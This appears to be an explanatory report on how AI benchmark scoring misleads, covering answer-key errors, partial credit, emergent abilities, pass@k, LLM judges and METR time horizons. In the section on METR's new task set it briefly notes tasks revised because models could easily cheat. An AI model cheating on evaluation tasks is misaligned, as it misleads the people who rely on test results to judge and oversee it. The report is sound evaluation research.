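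Hu and colleagues tested twelve models on the original and corrected versions with the same software. The share of individual steps the models got right rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. The share of complete problems they solved, which requires getting every step right, rose more, from 9–27% to 69–92%.

Stating a missing convention does give the model a hint, but the model needs it because no amount of scientific ability would reveal which of two valid conventions someone else had picked. The team also tightened the lenient tests, and for the four models it studied in detail, it traced each of the 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction. After the corrections, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on complete problems, although most results come from single runs, so small differences in rank mean little.

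### Error rates in flagged questions

The percentages in these audits are easy to misread because reviewers usually look first where they expect to find faults. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but it had chosen tasks that o3 had trouble with. The tasks with confirmed flaws make up 16.4% of all 500.

The difference is much larger in the cybersecurity audit. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and an automated checker that could search the web examined 998 of them. It confirmed that the key was wrong on 238, or 23.8% of those it checked, and dismissed 653 flags as false alarms. The 238 confirmed errors are only 0.5% of the 48,662 questions in the audit. The true rate is probably higher, since models may agree with a wrong key. The 23.8% measures how well the flagging worked and is a poor estimate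 of the error rate across the benchmarks.

Rates also vary a lot between benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed at most 3.1% of the questions from any of 14 established benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revisions, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

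The Jais 3 team reviewed only questions that at least one of its selected models had failed, and acknowledges that this misses faults in questions that every model passed. In such an audit, if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the error raises their scores and nobody reviews it. Estimating the error rate of a whole benchmark, or the net effect of errors on its scores, therefore requires a random sample that includes questions the models passed.

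## All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

A benchmark with fair tests and a correct answer key can still give misleading scores because of how it treats partly correct work. Many benchmarks give credit only when everything is right. Exact match works this way, as does SWE-bench, which requires a code change to pass every test. These rules are simple and often match what users want, but on tasks with many steps they can hide large improvements in a model's skill until the model is nearly perfect.

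### How errors multiply over many steps

Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, so that success on one makes success on the next neither more nor less likely, the probability of getting two steps right is p × p. For all L steps it is

P(all right) = p^L

The same arithmetic applied to the Tower of Hanoi, where a small chance of error on each move made failure almost certain on long solutions.

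| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right | Average number of wrong steps in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

If four successive models get 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of steps right, the first three score less than 0.1% on a 20-step task with all-or-nothing scoring, and the fourth scores about 1%. If the next two models get 90% and 99% of steps right, their scores rise to 12% and 82%. Someone who saw only these scores would think the models had learned nothing for three generations and then suddenly acquired a new skill, although the success rate per step had been rising steadily.

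The effect is stronger for longer tasks. A small relative improvement in the per-step success rate p produces a relative improvement about L times as large in the score on an L-step task. For example, raising p from 90% to 90.9%, a relative improvement of 1%, raises the score on a 20-step task by about a fifth, from 12.2% to 14.8%.

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 1% of the time, if its errors are independent and any error fails the task. The 1% score is an accurate measure of how reliably the model completes the whole task. It becomes an underestimate when people read it as a measure of the skill each step requires, or conclude that the model is nowhere near success.

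### Small tests turn low rates into zeros

Small tests make the problem worse because they often can't distinguish a low success rate from zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance (0.995^200) of failing every item on a 200-item test. A test would need about 600 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

A model that scores zero out of 200 could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a task with 20 independent steps, a 1.5% success rate corresponds to getting each step right 81% of the time. A score of zero could therefore come from a model that fails at every step or from one that gets four steps in five right.

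### The debate over emergent abilities

Both effects are central to a long argument about whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If that is also true of dangerous abilities, one could appear without warning when a developer trains a larger model.

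#### The case that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Their explanation starts with a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so the probability of getting an answer of L tokens exactly right is roughly

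accuracy ≈ exp(−L × loss)

If the per-token loss on a 20-token answer halves repeatedly, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, exact-match accuracy rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and 37%.

They tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and changes needed to correct an answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

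They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

Jumps in the multiple-choice grade come from a threshold, not from multiplying errors, since the model makes only one choice. Suppose a model gives the most likely wrong option a probability of 35%. The grade stays at 0 while the probability of the right option climbs from 10% to 34%, and at 36% it becomes 1. The Brier score has no such threshold. It adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and the ideal (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps of LaMDA, a family of Google models,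 disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. This is stronger evidence than the 92% figure, which would mean less if BIG-Bench used those two metrics more often than others.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Networks that compress and rebuild pictures made steadily smaller errors as they grew, but when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they earned credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

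The image experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism concerns the earlier reports of them.

#### Whether exact match is the right measure

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

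Edit distance illustrates the second point. If the right answer is 2000, then 1000 has one wrong digit and 1999 has four, even though 1999 is much closer in value.

Wei also gave examples in which a smoother metric didn't remove the jump. When models had to write words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve bent sharply at a certain model size. On some BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rose abruptly at the same model size as exact match. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it helped researchers predict when exact-match scores would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that it did.

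Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested how well edit distance tracks exact match on a word-unscrambling task. As models grew, edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, while exact match stayed flat and then rose sharply. Edit distance also barely separated easy questions from hard ones. One plausible reason is that a model can get closer to the answer by copying the right letters without working out the word. Wu and Lo also tried measuring how similar the answer and the reference are in meaning, but this tracked exact match poorly too. A measure that improves smoothly is therefore of little use for forecasting unless it closely tracks success.

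#### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and compared them by their average training loss. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved smoothly from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K arithmetic problems in English and Chinese), performance was no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

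For the two multiple-choice exams, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than that, so it can improve just by becoming less confident. The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA could in principle include some improvement of this kind.

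Wu and Lo found that a flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. They ran 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then better, while performance on the easiest improved, declined and improved again. The two trends roughly offset each other until both turned upwards, and then the overall score rose sharply.

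One of the hard questions asks what heat "doesn't" do according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to an answer that would have been right without the "doesn't". They had probably learned the physics, or at least the familiar phrase, before they could handle the negation.

Wu and Lo used this pattern to try to predict the jump in accuracy. Using only results from models too small to show the jump, they fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, then combined the curves into a forecast of accuracy. The forecast showed the coming rise on all three datasets they tried. But they had chosen the shapes of the curves after seeing the pattern, and some other shapes gave bad forecasts, so their method is a promising but unproven answer to Wei's challenge.

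#### Luck in training

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with both sides. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much a result depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then tested the models on numbers longer than those in training.

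At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that failed and those that did well. The probability of success mostly rose gradually with model size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to succeed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token, so the scoring rule had not created them.

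A small Qwen model showed a similar split on MMLU. Researchers reset its final layer to random values 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group scored close to 0% and the other 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all.

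This suggests that models that hadn't reached the MMLU threshold Du and colleagues found may have known some of the material but been unable to express it as a choice among four letters. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because GSM8K has no answer options and its scores began to rise at about the same loss. Zhao and colleagues used very small or partly reset models because training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so it remains unknown how much luck matters for the largest models.

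#### What survives

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that exact-match scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, and that a small test can make a low success rate look like zero. This claim has held up well, and Wei accepts that it describes some tasks. The broader idea that all jumps would vanish under a better metric has not held up, since some remain when performance is measured by Brier score or loss.

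The p^L model's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, and that the error rate isn't constant either. The formula's prediction can therefore be far off. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of a test's 20-step tasks, and gets each step right 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate per step is 90%, for which the formula predicts a score of 12%. The real score would be about 51%, because the model completes all the easy tasks. Errors can also cluster, as when one misunderstanding spoils ten later steps, and an agent may notice a mistake and fix it.

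The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why scores can rise sharply than for inferring a hidden skill from a low score. A model that scores 12% on 20-step tasks might have a 90% chance of getting each step right on every task, or it might complete 12% of the tasks perfectly and fail the rest at the first step. We need the results for individual steps to tell which is true.

### SlopCodeBench and its three scores

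*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports scores under strict and lenient rules side by side. It tests whether coding agents can keep extending their own programs, which is how people usually develop software. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and the code it has already written, but it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for other programming languages and more complex searches.

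The tests fall into four groups. Core tests check behaviour that the requirements state or show in an example. Functionality tests check the new features more thoroughly, error tests check how the program handles failures, and regression tests repeat those from earlier checkpoints. The benchmark combines them in three ways:

- The strict score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes every test, including the regression tests.
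- The isolated score leaves out the regression tests but requires all the others.
- The core score requires only the core tests.

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page shows how much the rule matters:

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |

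Each of these models leads the leaderboard under one of the rules. They are only one to nine checkpoints apart, so their order may be partly luck. Changing the rule makes a much larger difference. GPT-6 Astra passed 32 of the 196 checkpoints under the strict rule and 136 under the core rule.

Most of that difference comes from failed functionality and error tests rather than old mistakes. Dropping the regression tests raises Astra's score by 15 points, and also dropping the functionality and error tests raises it by another 38. The agent usually builds the features the requirements describe, but misses details or unusual cases that it has to work out for itself.

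#### Near misses

Some attempts that fail under strict scoring pass almost every test. Gabriel Orlanski describes several in a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems. On the last checkpoint of a program for analysing digital circuits, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 554 of 557 tests and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 553, so both failed under the strict rule. If an agent had an independent 99.5% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 557 only about 6% of the time.

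The number of failed tests is a poor measure of how serious the failures are. GPT-5.3 Codex failed three tests, two of them core, while Opus 4.6 failed four, none of them core. The share of tests passed also overstates the quality of the new work. The test set already had 428 tests four checkpoints earlier, so most of the 557 probably checked old features. GPT-5.3 Codex passed 99.5% of all the tests but only 15 of the 17 core ones.

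A second problem shows how one mistake can cause several test failures. The agents had to build a server that runs commands, and at the third checkpoint Opus 4.6's server wrongly rejected one type of input. That left Opus seven tests behind GPT-5.3 Codex, and the gap was still there two checkpoints later. Both agents passed at least 90% of the tests at each of the five checkpoints for which Orlanski gives results, but neither passed every test at any of them, so both would score zero on all five under the strict rule.

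#### Which score to believe

The strict rule is well justified here because the benchmark tests whether a program keeps working as it grows, and a company has a real problem if adding a feature breaks an old one. Even under the lenient rule, agents do worse as a problem goes on. Orlanski and colleagues report that the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, although the later features may also have been harder.

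The strict rule is much more vulnerable to a faulty test, however. One test that rejects correct work is enough to fail a checkpoint and, when rerun as a regression test, every checkpoint after it. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed the tests and confirmed that every problem was solvable in principle, but none of the 15 models in their main comparison passed all the checkpoints of any problem. The strict score measures how often an agent produces a complete and lasting solution, so Astra's 16% is not the share of requested features it can build.

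### The case for partial credit

Partial credit can distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that makes no progress, which matters most when a task has many requirements. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks and recalculated the scores under different rules. One of the benchmarks has 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each, and an agent must pass every check to complete a task. If an agent passed each check independently 90% of the time, it would complete about 0.2% of the tasks. The paper found that agents can score close to zero under this kind of rule even when they pass many of the checks.

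Developers also learn little from scores near zero, because they can't tell whether a change to the model or the harness helped if both versions score zero. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, describing their final result as easy to compare but a poor guide to partial progress. Partial credit also helps forecasters, because steady improvement on individual steps may be visible long before complete solutions appear.

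### The case against partial credit

Partial credit can make an agent look more useful than it is, because much work is useless until it is complete. An agent that fills in a bank transfer correctly except for the account number has done most of the steps, but the money goes to the wrong person. A program with one missing bracket may not run.

Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing, if the checklist includes items such as leaving other files unchanged. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in PowerPoint, therefore requires a score of 0 for an agent that makes no relevant progress. Credit above that should ideally be proportional to how much of the task the agent completed.

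Deciding how much progress an agent has made often takes judgement. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* cites evidence that when language models grade individual steps, the results can depend on how the labels are defined and on the judge's biases. Its own method lets the judge abstain when the record of a run doesn't contain enough evidence.

On *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, the leading model on tasks with several rounds of conversation depended on the judge under partial credit but not under all-or-nothing scoring. Claude Opus had the highest rate of complete success whether GPT Sol or Opus itself did the grading. With partial credit, Opus led when Sol did the grading, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus did. The differences between models on these tasks were too uncertain to establish a winner under either scoring rule, so this is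 only weak evidence that the choice of judge can affect partial-credit rankings.

### Rules between the extremes

Some benchmarks give partial credit only after an agent has met the most important requirements. In the single-turn tasks of *Bank-World*, an agent has to make the right main decision and complete the required actions. Together these are worth 50–60% of the score, and an agent that fails either gets zero for the task. The remaining credit depends on less important details. *Bank-World* reports the average score alongside the share of attempts that met every requirement.

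This kind of rule still depends on which items the designers call essential. *PPT-Eval* describes an agent that was asked to add a processor to a diagram. It drew a new circle for the processor but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the diagram. Under a rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, failing a critical item would have reduced the score to zero. PPT-Eval changed the rule so that critical items still count for more, but the agent gets some credit for the circle. Someone who wants to know whether the slide is ready to present would prefer the earlier rule, while a developer trying to improve the agent would learn more from the new one.

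The way a benchmark averages its results can undo the benefit of partial credit. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored SWE-fficiency, a test of how much agents can speed up software, and counted how many statistically distinct tiers each scoring rule could separate seven models into. Pass/fail scoring against an expert's speedup gave four tiers, and partial credit up to the expert's level gave five. The official score gave only one, even though it measures speedup on a continuous scale. It uses a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest values the most weight, so a few failed tasks dominated the result.

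Dong and colleagues found that the top ten models on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, were indistinguishable when each contest was scored as a pass or fail against the median human contestant. Giving partial credit for results below the median left the models tied, because the best ones had already passed most of the contests.

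## Success thresholds, repeated attempts and tests that run out of hard tasks

A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Testers therefore often run each task several times and must decide how many attempts have to succeed for the task to count as solved. Depending on that choice, the same runs can give a model a score near 100% or near zero.

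### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and makes k independent attempts. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, the results are:

| Rule | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | p | 30% | Typical use |
| At least one success in k attempts (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 97% | Whether success is possible |
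| Success on all k attempts | p^k | 0.0006% | Reliability |

(The last formula is the one that gave the chance of getting every step of a long task right.)

The 30% single-attempt score is the right figure for someone who asks a chatbot one question and acts on the answer. An attacker who can try ten times to break into a network needs only one success and can easily tell when an attempt has worked, so the 97% chance of at least one success is a better guide. A bank that needs ten payments in a row to go through correctly should use the 0.0006% chance that all ten succeed. The single-attempt score therefore underestimates the attacker's chances and greatly overestimates the bank's.

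Pass@k is a useful measure of what people can get from a model only if they can identify the successful attempt. This is easy when the attempts are computer programs and there are good tests to run on them, but much harder when they are ten business plans.

An average score also doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task and a model that always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest would both score 30%, but the first would have a pass@10 score of 97% and the second 30%. Real models fall in between. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

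Even the calculation of pass@k can produce an underestimate. Testers don't know p, so it is tempting to put the observed success rate into the formula. If the true rate is 10% and the tester makes ten attempts, this gives a pass@10 of 49% on average, although the true value is 65%. The standard method avoids the error. If c of n attempts succeeded,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With three successes in ten attempts, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain none, so pass@5 is about 92%.

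### Lucky guesses

Critics of pass@k object that it rewards luck. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a pass@10 of 94%. Luck matters much less when the answer could be any of a thousand numbers, because even 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

Researchers designed CoT-Pass@k, a variant of pass@k, to exclude lucky guesses. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. An attempt counts only if the answer is right and a second language model, the judge, approves the reasoning.

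Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether the judges notice bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in three languages and damaged copies of them in different ways. These are the shares that three judges approved:

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
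| One wrong number in the reasoning, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer at the end | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer all the way through | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the reasoning did not measurably change any judge's approval rate. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning but keeping the right answer lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points. R1-distill, the judge that the metric's inventors used, approved most of the wrong answers.

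V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were more likely to approve a wrong answer when the same error ran through the whole solution. A lenient judge might reasonably overlook one wrong number as a slip, but these models seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

Because the judges miss planted errors, their verdicts can't show how much of a pass@k score is luck. With 64 attempts per problem, requiring their approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of small models and 4.1 points for a newer one, but the smaller drop doesn't establish that newer models guess less. The objection to pass@k is sound in principle, and the simplest protection is to use questions whose answers are hard to guess.

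Taşaltı and colleagues also found that repeated attempts don't make up for a bad test procedure. They gave two Qwen3.5 models 30 competition problems in English, with reasoning mode on. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the software cut off 84–90% of the responses, and pass@64 was 40.0%. With about 65,000 tokens, pass@64 was 96.7%. More attempts help when a model fails by chance, but a token limit that is too low for a problem can cut off nearly every attempt.

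### A score measured in working time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them.

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a single very slow person affects less. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

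chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, that is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ greatly. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were about 12 hours and about 1 hour and 10 minutes. (METR first put the 50% figure at about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve fitting.) These figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6, which gives the model a 74% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

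Someone who can check the work and try again may care most about the 12-hour figure. Someone who has to trust the first result would find even the 80% time horizon generous, since it allows one failure in five. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 99% gives about 20 seconds, but that estimate depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

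#### Errors that push the readings apart

The shape of the curve distorts estimates even at the 50% and 80% success thresholds. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports the effect of replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, but its 50% time horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved.

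This happens because the curve approaches 100% success on very easy tasks. Models occasionally fail those tasks, and the curve can fit the failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it drop below 80% sooner and reach 50% later. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% readings of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% readings by up to 100%.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise moves Opus 4.6's time horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, though the uncertainty is large. Both problems suggest that the 80% horizons of recent models are too low and the 50% horizons of the strongest models are too high.

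METR also lowers both readings by averaging only the times of people who finished a task, leaving out those who worked on it for hours and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, took the failed attempts into account and got time horizons 28–47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress on these tasks is therefore better established than the time horizon of any one model, unless the people METR hired for the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

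### When the hard tasks run out

If the longest task in a test takes a person 30 hours, a model that could do 100-hour tasks will score no higher than one that can barely do the 30-hour ones. This ceiling effect makes the strongest models look closer in ability than they are. Broken tasks reduce the highest achievable score below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but when a model nears the limit of a test's difficulty, they depend heavily on a few difficult tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which the model did very well. Those successes look genuine, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the tasks, and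 METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

A time horizon estimate can also come out much too high when the model fails too few of the difficult tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out any reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The fitted curve for the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a 50% time horizon of 150 minutes, but the data barely limited how high the true value could be.

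The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that no longer separated easy questions from hard ones gave an estimate of 9 minutes. A reader questioned the assumption of total failure because the fitted curve didn't predict it. The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative when the model passes nearly everything, and that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, based as much on judgement as on measurement.

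#### A new set of tasks

Adding harder tasks is the obvious remedy, but it also changes the measurement. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in early 2026, METR went from 170 tasks to 228 and from 14 to 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, in many cases because the description was confusing, the grader made mistakes or models could easily cheat. It then measured some of the models again:

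| Model | Old 50% time horizon | New 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, progress since 2023 looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

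The old tasks may have limited how high newer models could score, which would partly explain the change for GPT-5, but such a ceiling can't explain why GPT-4's result fell. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, though this had a smaller effect.

Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to about 12. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The improvement also didn't last long. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

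#### Longer tasks and tasks without a clear answer

METR published results on a still harder set of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on those capabilities therefore continued after the older tasks could no longer measure it reliably.

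METR also included work that depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These low scores may well be accurate, and they show why a long time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean a model can do every job of that length.

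Measuring the strongest models against human completion times is getting more expensive and less certain. If a task takes an expert a week, each timing requires a week of paid work. Grading is also hard because many long projects don't have an answer that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Testers can use only tasks with checkable answers and miss much of what matters, or rely on human graders, who may disagree.

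### Why percentages have no fixed unit

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, but a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. Going from 20% to 30% may take a much larger or smaller improvement than going from 70% to 80%, depending on which tasks the designers included.

Suppose the longest task that a series of models can do doubles with every generation, and two tests contain different mixes of short and long tasks:

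| Longest task the model can do | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 90% | 90% |

On test A, the gains are 50, 20 and then 10 points, so progress seems to be slowing. On test B, the same models show gains of 10, 20 and then 50 points, so progress seems to be speeding up. The results differ because half of test A's tasks are one to two hours long, while half of test B's are four to eight hours long.

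Both tests rank the models correctly, so percentage scores can still be useful for comparing models, but they are a poor basis for claims about the speed of progress. A sudden jump is as hard to interpret as a slowdown. If 60 problems in a test of 300 all depend on one skill, a model that learns it would gain 20 percentage points at once. Interpreting either kind of change requires checking which tasks the models started to solve and which they still fail.

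Time horizons are appealing in large part because human working time is a more natural unit, but difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost as METR assumes.

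A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a constant rate would seem to speed up in the easier range and slow down after it. Fithian recommends publishing time horizons with plots of how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans, especially as new tests add longer tasks.

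## Scoring against humans: the case of ARC-AGI-3

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, compares models with people more directly, by counting the moves each needs to finish a level. When the foundation released it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A low score depends on the scoring formula, the choice of human players and how much the harness lets the model remember, as well as on the model itself.

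### The games

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the controls do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. Nothing changes between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and tried to make every game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has worked out so far.

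Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing leading models and 55 are for a prize competition. The foundation tested its games on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, all seeing it for the first time, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

### How the score works

The score for a level compares the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

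level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

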